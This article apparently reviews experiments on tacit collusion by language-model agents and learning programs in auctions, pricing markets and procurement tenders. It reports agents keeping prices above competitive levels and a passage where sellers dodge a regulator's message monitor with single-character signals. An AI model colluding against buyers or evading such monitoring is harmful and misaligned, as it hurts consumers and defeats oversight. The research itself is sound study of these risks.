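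Both copies had the same value for the item, which was 1, 3.2 or 10 depending on the run. Each run lasted 300 auctions. After every auction, the software reported to each bidder whether it had won and the lowest bid that would have won. The prompt contained the bidder's value, its results from the last 100 auctions, and notes the model had written after the previous auction so that it could carry out a plan over time.

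Fish and colleagues used two versions of the prompt that differed in one clause. Both told the model to maximise the user's long-run profit and encouraged it to explore different strategies. The researchers reminded the model in one version that "lower bids will lead to lower payments and thus higher profits" when it wins, and in the other that "higher bids will make you more likely to win the auction". Neither instruction mentioned cooperating with the rival or punishing it.

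In March 2024, the researchers ran each version four times at each value, for 24 runs in total. Each bidder's average profit was 0.115 times the item's value with the clause about low payments and 0.006 times the value with the clause about winning.

The average winning bid follows from these profits. The loser earns nothing, so the two bidders' combined profit is the item's value, v, minus the winning bid. With the clause about low payments, the combined profit averages 2 × 0.115v = 0.23v, so the average winning bid is 77% of value. With the clause about winning, the combined profit averages 0.012v, so the average winning bid is about 99% of value.

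| | Average price, as a share of value | Each bidder's average profit, as a share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, second-price | 95% | 2.5% |
| Q-learning, first-price | 24% | 38% |
| GPT-4, first-price, clause about winning | 99% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4, first-price, clause about low payments | 77% | 11.5% |

In a single auction of this kind, both bidders should bid their full value or a cent less. GPT-4 bid close to this level with one prompt, but with the other its bids saved its owners nearly a quarter of the price. Even then, each bidder would have earned far more, about half the item's value per auction, if both had bid close to zero.

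GPT-4 bid low even though it received the same information that made the Q-learning programs compete. It could see up to 100 past results, so it could have noticed a rival's higher bid and responded to it, as Banchio and Skrzypacz feared. Another possible reason is that GPT-4 didn't calculate what its other bids would have earned, whereas a Q-learning program uses the information in a fixed formula.

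### Restraint or habit?

GPT-4 passed up an easy gain, at least in the short run, and this restraint could be tacit collusion. If a rival keeps bidding 77% of value, a bidder who offers slightly more wins every time and earns almost 23% of value per auction, twice what it earns by sharing the wins.

The low bids could also reflect a general tendency to bid low. OpenAI's later model GPT-4o tended to bid below its value whatever the rules, even in Shah and colleagues' one-off auctions, where its bid could not affect later rounds. A model with this tendency would produce prices well below value in Fish and colleagues' auctions even if its bids did not depend on its rival's behavior.

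Whether bids of 77% of value count as low also depends on the benchmark. As Fish and colleagues describe it, the prompt gave each bidder its own value and did not mention its rival's. A model that assumed the textbook case, in which the rival's value is unknown, would bid half its value, so 77% would be too high. The bids look low only because the two values were identical, which the models would have had to infer from the results.

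A good learner would have discovered within 300 auctions that slightly higher bids win more often. But GPT-4o didn't improve with feedback either, so slow learning is a plausible explanation for GPT-4's behaviour.

The difference between the two prompts doesn't show whether the models kept bids down together. The clause about low payments might have led them to value a low shared price, or it might have made each bid less independently. Fish and colleagues examined how agents respond to a rival's moves in their main experiment, where language models set prices as sellers, but they report only bids and profits for the auctions.

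The auction results also come from a model released in 2023. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues reran their pricing experiment with GPT-5.2, a much stronger reasoning model, and again found prices above the competitive level. They did not rerun the auctions, where better reasoning might lead a model either to outbid its rival sooner or to hold back sooner.

### Holding out for a larger payout

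In *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion*, Tolety (2025) found signs of coordination in a different format, the Dutch auction, where the price moves step by step until a bidder accepts it and wins. Several language models took part in repeated auctions without being able to communicate. A platform posted payouts, and the models chose when to accept. Because they received the payout rather than paying it, they gained from high prices, as suppliers do in a reverse auction.

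Suppose a platform offers 10 for a delivery and raises the offer by 1 at a time until a courier accepts. The job costs each of two couriers 12. If they compete, one will accept at about 13. If both wait until the offer reaches 20 and a coin toss decides who gets the job, each earns 4 on average. A courier who accepts at 19 gets the job for certain and earns 7, but the other courier may accept earlier next time.

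Tolety derives a formula for when such waiting can last. As in the first-price example, it compares a bidder's immediate gain from deviating with the profits the bidder would lose later.

The first-price example also shows why the number of bidders matters. Suppose n bidders share an item worth 100 at a price close to zero. Each earns 100/n per auction on average, while a bidder who breaks ranks earns almost 100 once and nothing afterwards. With these figures, low bidding can last only if

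δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The threshold is 0.5 with two bidders, 0.8 with five and 0.9 with ten. It rises because each extra bidder reduces the reward for cooperating but doesn't change the payoff from defecting.

The language models behaved as this reasoning suggests. In small auctions, prices were consistently more favourable to the bidders than competition predicts, and they returned to competitive levels as Tolety added bidders. Impatience may not be the whole explanation, because larger groups also find it harder to settle on a common plan without communication. In theory, bidders who value later profits almost as much as present ones could cooperate even in large groups.

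Some models coordinated by accepting at a focal point, a moment that stands out enough for each bidder to expect the others to choose it too. Others coordinated through patient strategies that followed the incentives in Tolety's theory. Tolety concludes that changing the structure of the market can do more to prevent collusion than limiting the models' capabilities. The obvious way for a platform to do this is to attract more bidders, which would fit Rawat's finding that the number of bidders mattered more than the design of the algorithms.

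Tolety describes these results as the first evidence of tacit collusion by language models acting as bidders. Fish and colleagues had collected their auction data 20 months earlier, but Tolety's results are harder to explain as a habit of bidding low. Habit alone would not explain why a model that held out for a larger payout stopped when it faced more rivals. But a model might also stop without having colluded, if it had learned that waiting is riskier in a crowded auction.

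### Bidders with instructions to cooperate

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) gives the most detailed account of language models agreeing on low bids. The agents ran on Google's Gemini Pro and bid for shares of a resource such as network capacity. Each agent pays its own bid and receives a proportional share, so an agent whose bid is a quarter of the total gets a quarter of the resource.

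If the whole resource is worth 2 to each of two agents, an agent that bids x against a rival's bid of y earns

2x/(x + y) − x.

In equilibrium both bid 0.5, and each earns 0.5. If both cut their bids to 0.1, each still gets half the resource but earns 0.9. Halving every bid never changes the shares, so by competing the agents spend more money without getting more of the resource in total.

| First agent's bid | Second agent's bid | First agent's profit | Second agent's profit |
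|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 1.13 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 1.21 |

As the last row shows, an agent whose rival bids 0.1 does best by bidding about 0.35, which earns 0.31 more than matching the rival's bid. But if the rival then returns to the equilibrium bid, both agents earn 0.4 less in the next round than they would have by cooperating, so a single round of punishment more than cancels the gain.

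Over successive runs of ten rounds, the agents lowered their bids and approached the most profitable outcome for both. In one run, the first agent bid 0.1 and the second bid 0.2, as in the second row of the table. The first agent reasoned that it was earning more than the 0.5 it had started with, and that its rival would probably drop to 0.1 after seeing its bid. So it stayed at 0.1 instead of retaliating.

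But the prompt gave the agents this plan. It explains that everyone earns more if all the agents lower their bids by the same factor. It sets the goal of "a low-bid cooperation state" and recommends signalling this with a bid well below the equilibrium. If the rival also bids low, the agent should match it, and if the rival takes advantage, the agent should punish it with a high bid in the next round. This shows that Gemini can carry out a collusive strategy through its bids alone, but not that it would choose one without being told to.

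The other prompts led to much less cooperation. When Yao and colleagues told the agents to maximise profit in the current round only, they reached the equilibrium. When told to maximise total profit over many rounds, but not given the advice on cooperating, the agents identified the game as repeated but changed their actions only slowly. Their exact behaviour under this prompt depended on their random opening moves.

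Yao and colleagues also tested how an agent responds when cooperation breaks down, in a game where two firms choose how much to produce. Once the agents had settled on low output, which kept the price high, the software made one firm raise its output sharply. The other agent raised its output in response, then returned to the cooperative level after the software made the first firm cut back. The agents also began to abandon cooperation in the ninth of ten rounds, and in the last round one chose the output that earned it the most. Fully rational agents would have reasoned back from the final round and never cooperated.

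With more than two agents, cooperation succeeded only when they could see one another's individual choices. When they saw only the total, their behaviour became somewhat erratic, although an agent needs only the total to calculate its own profit. Yao and colleagues attribute this to a concern for fairness, since an agent that sees only the total can't compare its choice with each of the others'. It also can't tell which of them has stopped cooperating.

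Hiding individual bids might therefore stop language models from cooperating. Banchio and Skrzypacz's programs, however, competed more when they learned more about their rival's bids. A seller deciding what to publish after each auction would need to know whether its bidders are language models or programs like these.

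## Do language-model sellers keep prices up?

Two sellers can keep prices high if each expects the other to retaliate against a price cut, just as two bidders can keep bids low. Language models have charged well above the competitive price in several simulated markets without being told to cooperate. In other experiments, the pattern weakened or disappeared when one seller was impatient or couldn't see its rival's prices. Some high prices seem to have come from habit rather than fear of retaliation.

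### Two sellers who can't communicate

Fish and colleagues, whose auctions appear in the previous section, ran their main experiment in a market with two sellers. Each seller was a separate copy of GPT-4 that set a price in each of 300 periods. A unit costs 1 to produce. The products differ slightly, so a lower price attracts many of the rival's customers but not all of them, and some people buy nothing if both prices are high. If the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, the first one sells

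100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) ÷ [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

units. The competitive price, meaning the one-shot equilibrium, is 1.47. A monopolist that owned both products would charge 1.92 for each. The formula gives these profits:

| First seller's price | Second seller's price | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| 1.92 | 1.92 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
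| 1.66 | 1.92 | 41.0 | 20.2 |

If both sellers charge 1.92, either can gain 7.3 for one period by cutting its price to 1.66. If the rival then returns to the competitive price for good, the seller that cut its price earns 11.4 less in every later period than if both had kept charging 1.92. By the same reasoning as in repeated auctions, high prices can last if the discount factor δ is at least 7.3/(7.3 + 11.4), or about 0.39.

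The prompt did not include these formulas. It gave each agent its cost, a price above which no customer would buy, both sellers' prices over the last 100 periods, and the agent's own sales and profits. As in the auctions, the prompt asked for long-run profit without mentioning cooperation or retaliation, and each agent kept notes for itself, with plans in one file and insights in another. The agents could not send messages and were not told that their rival was a program.

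Fish and colleagues chose GPT-4 because it was the only one of five models that found the most profitable price when it was the only seller. Claude 2.1 refused to continue in two of its three runs, on the grounds that its advice could "potentially manipulate prices".

### Changes in wording

The researchers compared two prompts, running each 21 times. In the profitability prompt, they added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". In the undercutting prompt, they added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

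Prices were above the competitive level with both prompts. They averaged 1.69 with the undercutting prompt. With the profitability prompt, prices were much higher, sometimes above 1.92, and profits were close to a monopolist's.

The undercutting prompt didn't give the model new information, because agents with the profitability prompt already answered yes all 20 times Fish and colleagues asked them whether charging less than a competitor usually sells more. But the undercutting prompt also encouraged "risky or aggressive" experiments, so we can't tell which of its words lowered prices.

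When the two sellers used different prompts, both prices stayed above the competitive level. The seller with the undercutting prompt charged less and earned more. A company whose agent helps keep prices up can therefore earn less than a rival whose agent does less to keep them up.

### Inserting a fear of price wars

To find out why the agents kept prices high, Fish and colleagues split the agents' plans into 88,419 sentences. Only 239 mentioned a price war, and nearly all of those were about avoiding one. The profitability prompt produced about 60% of them.

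A model's written reasons may not drive its choices, so the researchers tested whether the text affected prices. They rewound each run to a point between periods 2 and 13 and replaced one agent's plans with a sentence such as "Avoid drastic price drops to prevent the risk of an unhealthy price war". They also erased its insights, in case those contradicted the new plan. They then let the agent set its next price and compared it with the original.

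Across 3,024 such tests, the inserted sentences raised the price by an average of 0.039, or about 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. The effect was larger for agents with the undercutting prompt (0.058) than for those with the profitability prompt (0.020), perhaps because the second group already tended to avoid price wars.

When Fish and colleagues inserted sentences about undercutting instead, prices fell by 0.038. Erasing the old notes could have changed prices by itself, but both tests erased them, so the difference of 0.077 between the tests must come from what the inserted sentences said. The method shows that an agent's plans affect its next price, but not how much of the original high prices came from a fear of price wars, which the agents seldom mentioned.

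### Weak punishments

The agents responded to each other's prices. With the profitability prompt, a seller whose rival had cut its price by 0.10 charged about 0.010 less in the next period, on average, and roughly half of this reduction carried over from each period to the next. With the undercutting prompt, the seller charged only 0.002 less, and the reduction faded faster. Fish and colleagues describe this pattern as consistent with a reward-and-punishment strategy.

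The punishment is too mild to make a price cut unprofitable. Suppose both sellers charge 1.92 and one permanently cuts its price to 1.66. At the estimated rates, the other eventually lowers its price to about 1.87. The first seller then earns about 39 per period, up from 33.7. The estimates come from ordinary price movements, so the agents might react more strongly to a large cut. But they may have avoided price cuts because they predicted a price war that their rivals would never have started.

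### GPT-5.2

Fish and colleagues reran their experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, using the profitability prompt and the model's high reasoning setting in 21 runs. Despite the model's better reasoning, the average price over the last 50 periods was 1.79, still above the competitive level of 1.47 (the one-shot equilibrium). The monopoly price was 1.92.

The sellers also earned less than an efficient cartel would have. If both had always charged the average price of 1.79, each would have earned about 32.5, but the average profit was only 27.2. A few runs with prices far above the monopoly level would explain why the median price (1.72) was lower than the average and the median profit (29.2) was higher. The researchers did not rerun the undercutting prompt, so we don't know whether GPT-5.2 is as sensitive to wording as GPT-4 was.

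### When sellers can send messages

Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, let sellers talk to one another. In a double auction, buyers and sellers both post prices, and a trade takes place when a buyer bids at least as much as a seller asks. Five buyers and five sellers, all language models, traded a metal for 30 rounds, and each could trade one lot per round. A lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, and each trade's price was halfway between the bid and the ask.

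In the main version, the sellers ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and each could send the others one message per round. Agrawal and colleagues compared this with a version without messages, then added two kinds of pressure. In one, the prompt included a warning about a regulator, and another model read the messages. If that model found clear collusion, it limited all later messages to five characters. In the other, the sellers received a message from the company's chief executive threatening to decommission any agent that did not keep healthy profit margins. In a separate comparison, the researchers varied the sellers' models.

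| Sellers | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Approximate number of trades, out of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Messages and oversight | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| Messages and urgency | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| Messages, oversight and urgency | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |
| All GPT-4.1 | $91.44 | $603 | 53 |
| All Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $88.63 | $536 | 62 |
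| Three GPT-4.1, two Claude | $89.37 | $638 | 68 |

The last column estimates the number of trades by dividing total profit by the average profit per trade. It suggests that sellers who could send messages held out for better prices and lost about half of their trades. They charged $2.81 more per lot but earned 26% less in total, though neither difference is firm because the margins of error overlap. The margins also overlap for the prices that GPT-4.1 and Claude obtained, although Claude was more willing to lower its asking price to complete a trade.

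The messages did change how the sellers planned. A model that scored their reasoning found more attempts to coordinate when they could communicate, and their asking prices grew more alike over time. After the regulator restricted their messages, some sellers sent single characters such as a downward arrow, apparently to suggest a price. Fish and colleagues also point to a 2026 experiment by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, in which models used communication to collude.

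Oversight and urgency had clearer effects on price. Oversight lowered it by $4.28 and urgency raised it by $5.74, but oversight made almost no difference when combined with urgency. However, the sellers also learned from the chief executive's message that management was tracking the average price of their completed trades. A seller could raise that average by refusing low-priced trades, without help from the others.

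The benchmark is also a problem. Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price because it is halfway between cost and value. But supply equals demand at any price between $80 and $100, because all five sellers want to sell and all five buyers want to buy. At $96, the sellers got most of the gains from each trade, which they could do by bargaining hard individually.

### High prices without a cartel

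*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated, with language models, a double-auction experiment that the economist Vernon Smith published in 1962. There were 11 buyers and 11 sellers, whose values and costs ranged from $0.75 to $3.25. At the single competitive price, $2.00, supply equals demand at six trades. The models could not send messages, and each experiment lasted five rounds.

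| Final round | Average price | Trades | Spread of prices around $2.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Smith) | $2.03 | 6 | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $2.13 | 6.2 | 11.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2.24 | 4.1 | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | $1.82 | 3.5 | 15.6% |

Gemini's prices were 12% too high, but GPT-5.4's were 9% too low, and both models missed profitable trades. GPT-5.4 agents kept improving their offers one cent at a time and usually waited until bids and asks had almost met. Many rounds ended before they traded. The missed trades hurt both buyers and sellers, so this looks more like poor trading than a sellers' cartel.

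Agrawal and colleagues cited one-cent reductions in asking prices as an example of a signal that a seller wants to cooperate. Such steps were routine in Struski and colleagues' markets, where they made up over 90% of the improvements that GPT-5.4 mini's sellers made to the best asking price. Struski and colleagues conclude that neither these steps nor prices above equilibrium are good evidence of collusion, because models may not reach the competitive price even when they aren't colluding. They didn't test for collusion, so their results weaken the evidence of it but don't show that the earlier sellers acted independently.

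### Patience and instructions

Fish and colleagues tested whether less patient sellers would charge less by adding to the undercutting prompt that "profit received sooner is always preferred to profit received later". The average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents wrote about price wars more often.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that prices depended heavily on how patient the sellers were. They used the same kind of market and a smaller open model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and stated the discount factor δ in the prompt. The price averaged 1.80 when both sellers had δ = 0.95 and 1.47, the competitive price, when both had δ = 0. When only one seller was patient, it averaged 1.62.

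The two results don't necessarily conflict. High prices can last in this market with a discount factor (δ) of only 0.39, so a mild preference for early profit shouldn't change much. But Keppo and colleagues told the impatient sellers to ignore the future altogether.

The researchers also tried OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with five runs per condition. Two patient sellers charged an average of 2.31, well above the monopoly price. If both charged that much, they would each earn about 24, barely more than under competition. Making one of them impatient lowered the average price to 2.00. Keppo and colleagues count this as weaker collusion, but it is closer to the outcome a cartel would choose, because two sellers charging 2.00 would each earn about 33, almost as much as a monopolist would.

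An instruction to avoid collusion cut the price that two patient GPT-5-mini sellers charged to 1.04, just above cost. At that price each seller earns about a tenth of the competitive profit, so few companies would want to use such an instruction. It may also fail in other kinds of markets. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which firms chose quantities instead of prices, and banning collusion in the prompt did not reduce it.

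### The number of sellers

Keppo and colleagues also ran their DeepSeek model in markets with up to five patient sellers. They report that prices were 22% above the competitive level with two sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. But they measured every market against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. That price falls as sellers are added, while the monopoly price rises because each new product attracts more customers. Using the right benchmark for each market changes the picture:

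| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Price charged | Distance from competitive to monopoly price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.47 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 73% |
| Three | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 100% |
| Four | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 42% |
| Five | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 26% |

With three sellers, the agents charged exactly the monopoly price of 2.00, though they may have settled on it because it is a round number. With five, they never agreed on a stable price, but even the lowest price in the final period was on average about 15% above the competitive level.

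The choice of model affects prices as much as the number of sellers does. In Lee's markets, which also had four sellers, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 charged an average of 1.91, while the DeepSeek model charged an average of 1.63.

### What each seller sees

A seller can't punish price cuts that it doesn't notice. Keppo and colleagues show how this changes the condition for lasting high prices. If a price cut gains G at once, costs L in each later period once the rival retaliates, and has a chance ρ of being noticed, high prices can last only if

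δ ≥ G/(G + ρL).

With the earlier figures, G is 7.3 and L is 11.4, so the threshold is 0.39 if the rival always notices and 0.72 if it notices a quarter of the time. If the rival never notices, no amount of patience is enough. In the experiment, the average price fell from 1.80 to 1.58 when one DeepSeek seller saw both sellers' past prices and the other saw only its own.

In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) began with agents much like those of Fish and colleagues, which set a new price every period after seeing the full record of recent prices. These agents charged about as much as a monopolist. Either hiding the rival's price or replacing the record with a summary roughly halved the gap between their price and the competitive price. Doing both reduced it further. The gap fell to 13% of the difference between the monopoly and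 competitive prices when the agents also chose several possible prices with a probability for each, instead of a single price, and revised these choices only every 50 periods.

Shortening the record did not lower prices, so the form of an agent's memory mattered more than its length. At least 96% of the agents' notes discussed the rival's behaviour when the agents had full records and could see the rival's prices. That share fell to at most 6% when they had summaries and could not see those prices, and they wrote instead about which prices had earned them money.

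Bichler and colleagues found the same contrast in a more competitive market, where the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Theory predicts that prices there will fall almost to cost. But agents with full records kept prices so high that customers received only 15% of the gains from trade, compared with 95% when the agents worked from summaries.

Hiding prices does not reliably prevent high prices, however. When Bichler and colleagues paired one agent of each type in this market, the agent with only a summary of its own results could still infer from its sales that high prices were profitable. It followed its rival's price increases and stayed slightly cheaper most of the time. Near the end, the lower of the two prices averaged about 0.26, compared with about 0.13 under competition and a maximum allowed price of 0.36. The agent with less information earned 71%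 of the profit. Bichler and colleagues ran this test, and each of their others with agents of different types, only once.

### Markets with different models

Rival companies may well use different models. Lee tested this situation in September 2026 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model. All are cheap models, and Lee set their reasoning to the lowest level available. Every market had four sellers and was run 20 times, with 200 periods in each run. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

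The profit column in the table shows how much of the difference between competitive and monopoly profit the sellers captured. A run counts as settled if prices had almost stopped changing by the last 50 periods.

| Sellers | Average price | Share of extra profit captured | Settled runs, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 14 |
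| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% | 16 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 2.06 | 35% | 1 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | 1.55 | −4% | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | 1.55 | −11% | 2 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 5 |

Low profits don't always mean competition. GPT-5 nano earned less than competitive sellers would because it usually charged too much and drove customers away.

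Mixing models had no consistent effect on sellers' profits. Markets with two models were more or less profitable depending on the pair, and on average the mixed markets did not differ significantly from the others. Only the market with one of each model was clearly less profitable than the single-model markets of its members. Keppo and colleagues likewise found that pairing their DeepSeek model with a version less than half its size left the price almost unchanged, at 1.78, though the sellers took more than twice as long to settle.

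Pairing a language model with a different kind of algorithm was more disruptive. When one of Keppo and colleagues' two sellers used Q-learning, prices never settled and ended 2% to 8% above the competitive level. The language model tried to hold its price steady, but the Q-learning seller kept changing its own. A simpler rival can instead help push prices up. Bichler and colleagues paired a language-model agent with a program that raised its price whenever it made a sale and lowered it whenever it didn't. The agent matched each increase, and both reached the highest allowed price within 21 periods.

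Lee's records also show how the high prices arose. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, both far above the monopoly price. They cut their prices for about 30 periods and then almost stopped, so prices stayed near the level they had reached. The prompt allowed prices from 0 to 5 and gave a cost of 1. Claude's opening price is the midpoint of the allowed range, and Gemini's is the midpoint between the cost and the maximum. The opening prices may therefore have come from the numbers in the prompt, but Lee did not vary the range to check.

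When a rival undercut them after period 30, Gemini sellers lowered their price in the next period only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers only 18%. DeepSeek sellers benefited from this. In markets with two Gemini sellers, DeepSeek sellers charged 1.79 while Gemini sellers charged 1.85, and they captured 87% of the extra monopoly profit per seller, compared with 59% for Gemini. A rival that cut its price further could have earned much more. If three sellers charge the monopoly price and the fourth cuts to 1.50, the fourth seller's profit rises by about 70% for as long as the others don't respond.

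## What happens in procurement, where the lowest bid wins?

Governments and companies often buy through reverse auctions, where the winner's curse leads to underbidding instead of overbidding. *Labor Market Regulation and the Winners* (2022) explains that even if contractors' bids are right on average, the winning bid tends to be too low because it comes from the contractor who most underestimated the cost.

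Experienced construction executives suffered the winner's curse in a laboratory experiment. Language models have acted as suppliers in a simulation of Chinese drug procurement, but each had exact information about its own cost, so the curse could not occur.

### An example with four suppliers

Suppose that repairing a bridge will cost $500,000, whoever does the work. Four suppliers each estimate the cost to within $60,000. On average, their estimates will be $464,000, $488,000, $512,000 and $536,000. If each adds 5% for profit, the supplier with the lowest estimate wins with a bid of $487,200 and loses $12,800.

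| Amount each supplier adds to its estimate | Winner's average profit, four suppliers | Winner's average profit, seven suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −$36,000 | −$45,000 |
| 5% | −$12,800 | −$22,250 |
| $36,000 | $0 | −$9,000 |
| $60,000 (equilibrium) | +$24,000 | +$15,000 |

The equilibrium markup is about as large as the largest possible error, like the deduction in an ordinary common-value auction.

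Subcontractors can make the problem worse, according to *Construction Bidding and the Winner's Curse*. A general contractor may base its bid on the cheapest quote for each part of the job, and the cheapest quote for the wiring probably comes from an electrician who underestimated the work. If the electrician then backs out, the general contractor has to pay someone else more.

### Who pays when a bid is too low?

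If the supplier repairs the bridge as promised, it bears the whole loss, and the buyer gets $500,000 of work for $487,200. But the supplier may try to pass the loss on, for example by using cheaper materials where the buyer can't easily inspect them. The bridge's owner would then have to pay for new repairs sooner.

The construction trade site Groundbreak Carolinas lists three other responses: withdrawing the bid, pressing subcontractors to lower their prices, and overcharging for change orders, which are paid alterations to a contract. Suppose the buyer later wants a wider footpath, which costs $20,000 to build. The supplier can charge $40,000 because it would be difficult to bring in another builder halfway through. It then makes $7,200 on the whole job instead of losing $12,800.

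Some contractors bid low because they plan to recover the money through later changes to the contract. A contractor that expects to make $20,000 from those changes can afford to bid $20,000 less. The buyer can't tell from the price alone whether a low bid is deliberate or a mistake.

If the supplier fails before starting work, the buyer may have to turn to the next-lowest bidder, who asked for $512,400. Buyers often require a bond, a financial guarantee that compensates them if the supplier doesn't perform, which moves some of the loss to the guarantor. Without a bond, a supplier close to bankruptcy has little to lose by bidding too low. Hansen and Lott made a similar argument about laboratory bidders with little cash.

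### Construction executives in the laboratory

Dyer, Kagel and Levin (1989), in *A Comparison of Naive and Experienced Bidders in Common Value Offer Auctions*, tested whether professional experience prevents the curse. They compared economics students in Houston with executives from local construction companies, who had worked in the industry for more than 20 years on average.

In each auction, four people bid to supply an item that would cost between $50 and $250. Each had a private estimate of the cost that was off by at most $6, $12 or $24, depending on the round. The lowest bidder received the amount they bid and paid the true cost. The feedback and the bankruptcy rule were much the same as in Kagel and Levin's 1986 experiment.

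| | Students | Executives |
|---|---|---|
| Auctions | 96 | 24 |
| Winner's average profit | −$0.37 | −$1.01 |
| Equilibrium profit | $5.02 | $5.42 |
| Winning bids below the expected cost given the lowest estimate | 66% | 67% |
| All bids below that expected cost | 55% | 49% |

The executives did no better than the students. Their average loss was too small to distinguish from zero over 24 auctions, but their profits were clearly below the equilibrium level. They also showed little sign of learning.

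When estimates became less precise, the students did better because they raised their markups more, but the executives' losses grew.

The researchers then formed a group of seven from five of the executives and two experienced students. The executives bid slightly higher against more rivals, as they should, but not by enough. When estimates could be off by $12, the winner's average loss rose from $0.57 with four bidders to $1.98 with seven. The executives may have become more careful only because they were already losing money.

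When the highest cost estimate was announced, the winning bid rose by an average of $2.91, although it should have fallen by $1.60. This result comes from only 11 auctions. The announcement seems to have helped bidders correct their mistakes, as in Kagel and Levin's large groups. Publishing cost information can therefore protect suppliers from the winner's curse at the buyer's expense.

Other experiments support the main finding. In Lind and Plott's sellers' markets, as Kagel and Levin describe them, each person owned an item of unknown value and could sell or keep it. People who sold for too little earned less than they could have but couldn't go bankrupt, and the results were still largely the same. *Investigating the Winner's Curse Based on Decision Making in an Auction Environment* also found the curse in an online construction game with 42 participants.

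### How executives avoid the curse at work

The executives ran successful companies, so they can't have made such losses on every contract. Before the experiment, one of them asked, "What is my overhead at this time?" In a real tender, a company with idle workers can afford to bid less than a busy one. Some low bids therefore reflect lower costs, so winning is weaker evidence that a company underestimated the cost of the job.

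Dyer and Kagel (1996), in *Bidding in Common Value Auctions*, identify two further reasons. Contractors have learned to assess jobs in their own industry in ways that help them avoid bidding too low, and the industry lets them escape some of the consequences when they underbid. Even so, everyone whom Dyer and colleagues interviewed knew of projects that had lost a lot of money because of errors such as misjudging the weather or a subcontractor's reliability.

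Harrison and List (2007), in *Naturally Occurring Markets and Exogenous Laboratory Experiments*, tried to separate bidding skill from the ability to undo a bad purchase by studying dealers at a sports card show in Arizona. Some sellers there offer refunds, so a dealer who overpays can sometimes return the card. In the experiments, dealers in a familiar role avoided the winner's curse without relying on such arrangements, even when bidding for an abstract item. They often suffered from it when they had less information than the other bidders, a position dealers are rarely in.

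Dyer and colleagues concluded that people learn rules of thumb for a particular market rather than the theory behind them. They expect the winner's curse to be worst in new markets and in markets where bidders come and go. A company that sends a bidding agent into an unfamiliar market would face the same danger, unless the agent understands why the lowest estimate is probably too low.

### Q-learning suppliers

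Suppliers can also harm the buyer by keeping their bids high together. *AI Collusion in Procurement Auctions* (Tai, 2026), written for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium on American defence purchasing, simulates this with Q-learning, the trial-and-error method described earlier. The US military uses reverse auctions mainly for standard goods and routine services, where only price matters. Little is publicly known about the bidding algorithms real suppliers use.

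In the simulation, two programs bid for the same contract 100,000 times. The work costs nothing, the highest allowed bid is 1, and bids must be multiples of 1/6. The lower bid wins, and the programs split the contract if they tie. Unlike Banchio and Skrzypacz's programs, these can base each bid on both bids from the previous auction.

Tai ran the simulation 100 times. By the end, the programs bid about 0.6 on average, compared with a competitive bid of 1/6. Tai estimates that the buyer paid about three times the competitive price. The suppliers had no costs, so the same estimate applies to their profit.

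That multiple depends on the choice of benchmark. With two suppliers, 2/6 is also an equilibrium bid, because if both bid 2/6, each earns 1/6 on average and would earn the same by undercutting to 1/6. The price was only about 1.5 times this equilibrium bid, but the suppliers still captured about half of the largest profit they could have made.

The programs also seem to have learned to punish undercutting. In one run, both settled on bids of 2/3, which earned each of them 1/3 per auction. If the second program cut its bid to 1/2, the first would respond by bidding 1/6. The second would earn an extra 1/6 at first but at most 1/12 in the next auction, 1/4 less than usual, so even one round of punishment would make the cut unprofitable. Tai calls this evidence suggestive, since it comes from the programs' learned rules rather than a test that forced one of them to undercut.

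With three suppliers, the average bid fell to 2/6. This is still above the competitive level, because three suppliers sharing the contract at that price would earn 1/9 each, while any one of them could earn 1/6 by undercutting the others. Tai concludes that attracting more suppliers can save the government money even if they all use such algorithms.

The long training period makes the result less worrying for ordinary tenders. At one auction a day, 100,000 auctions would take 274 years. Suppliers could train their programs in simulations first, but real rivals might behave differently from the simulated ones. Electricity markets give learning programs more practice because the same few companies bid against one another repeatedly. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) found that programs in simulated electricity markets sometimes kept prices above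 the competitive level without being told to collude.

### A game with only two prices

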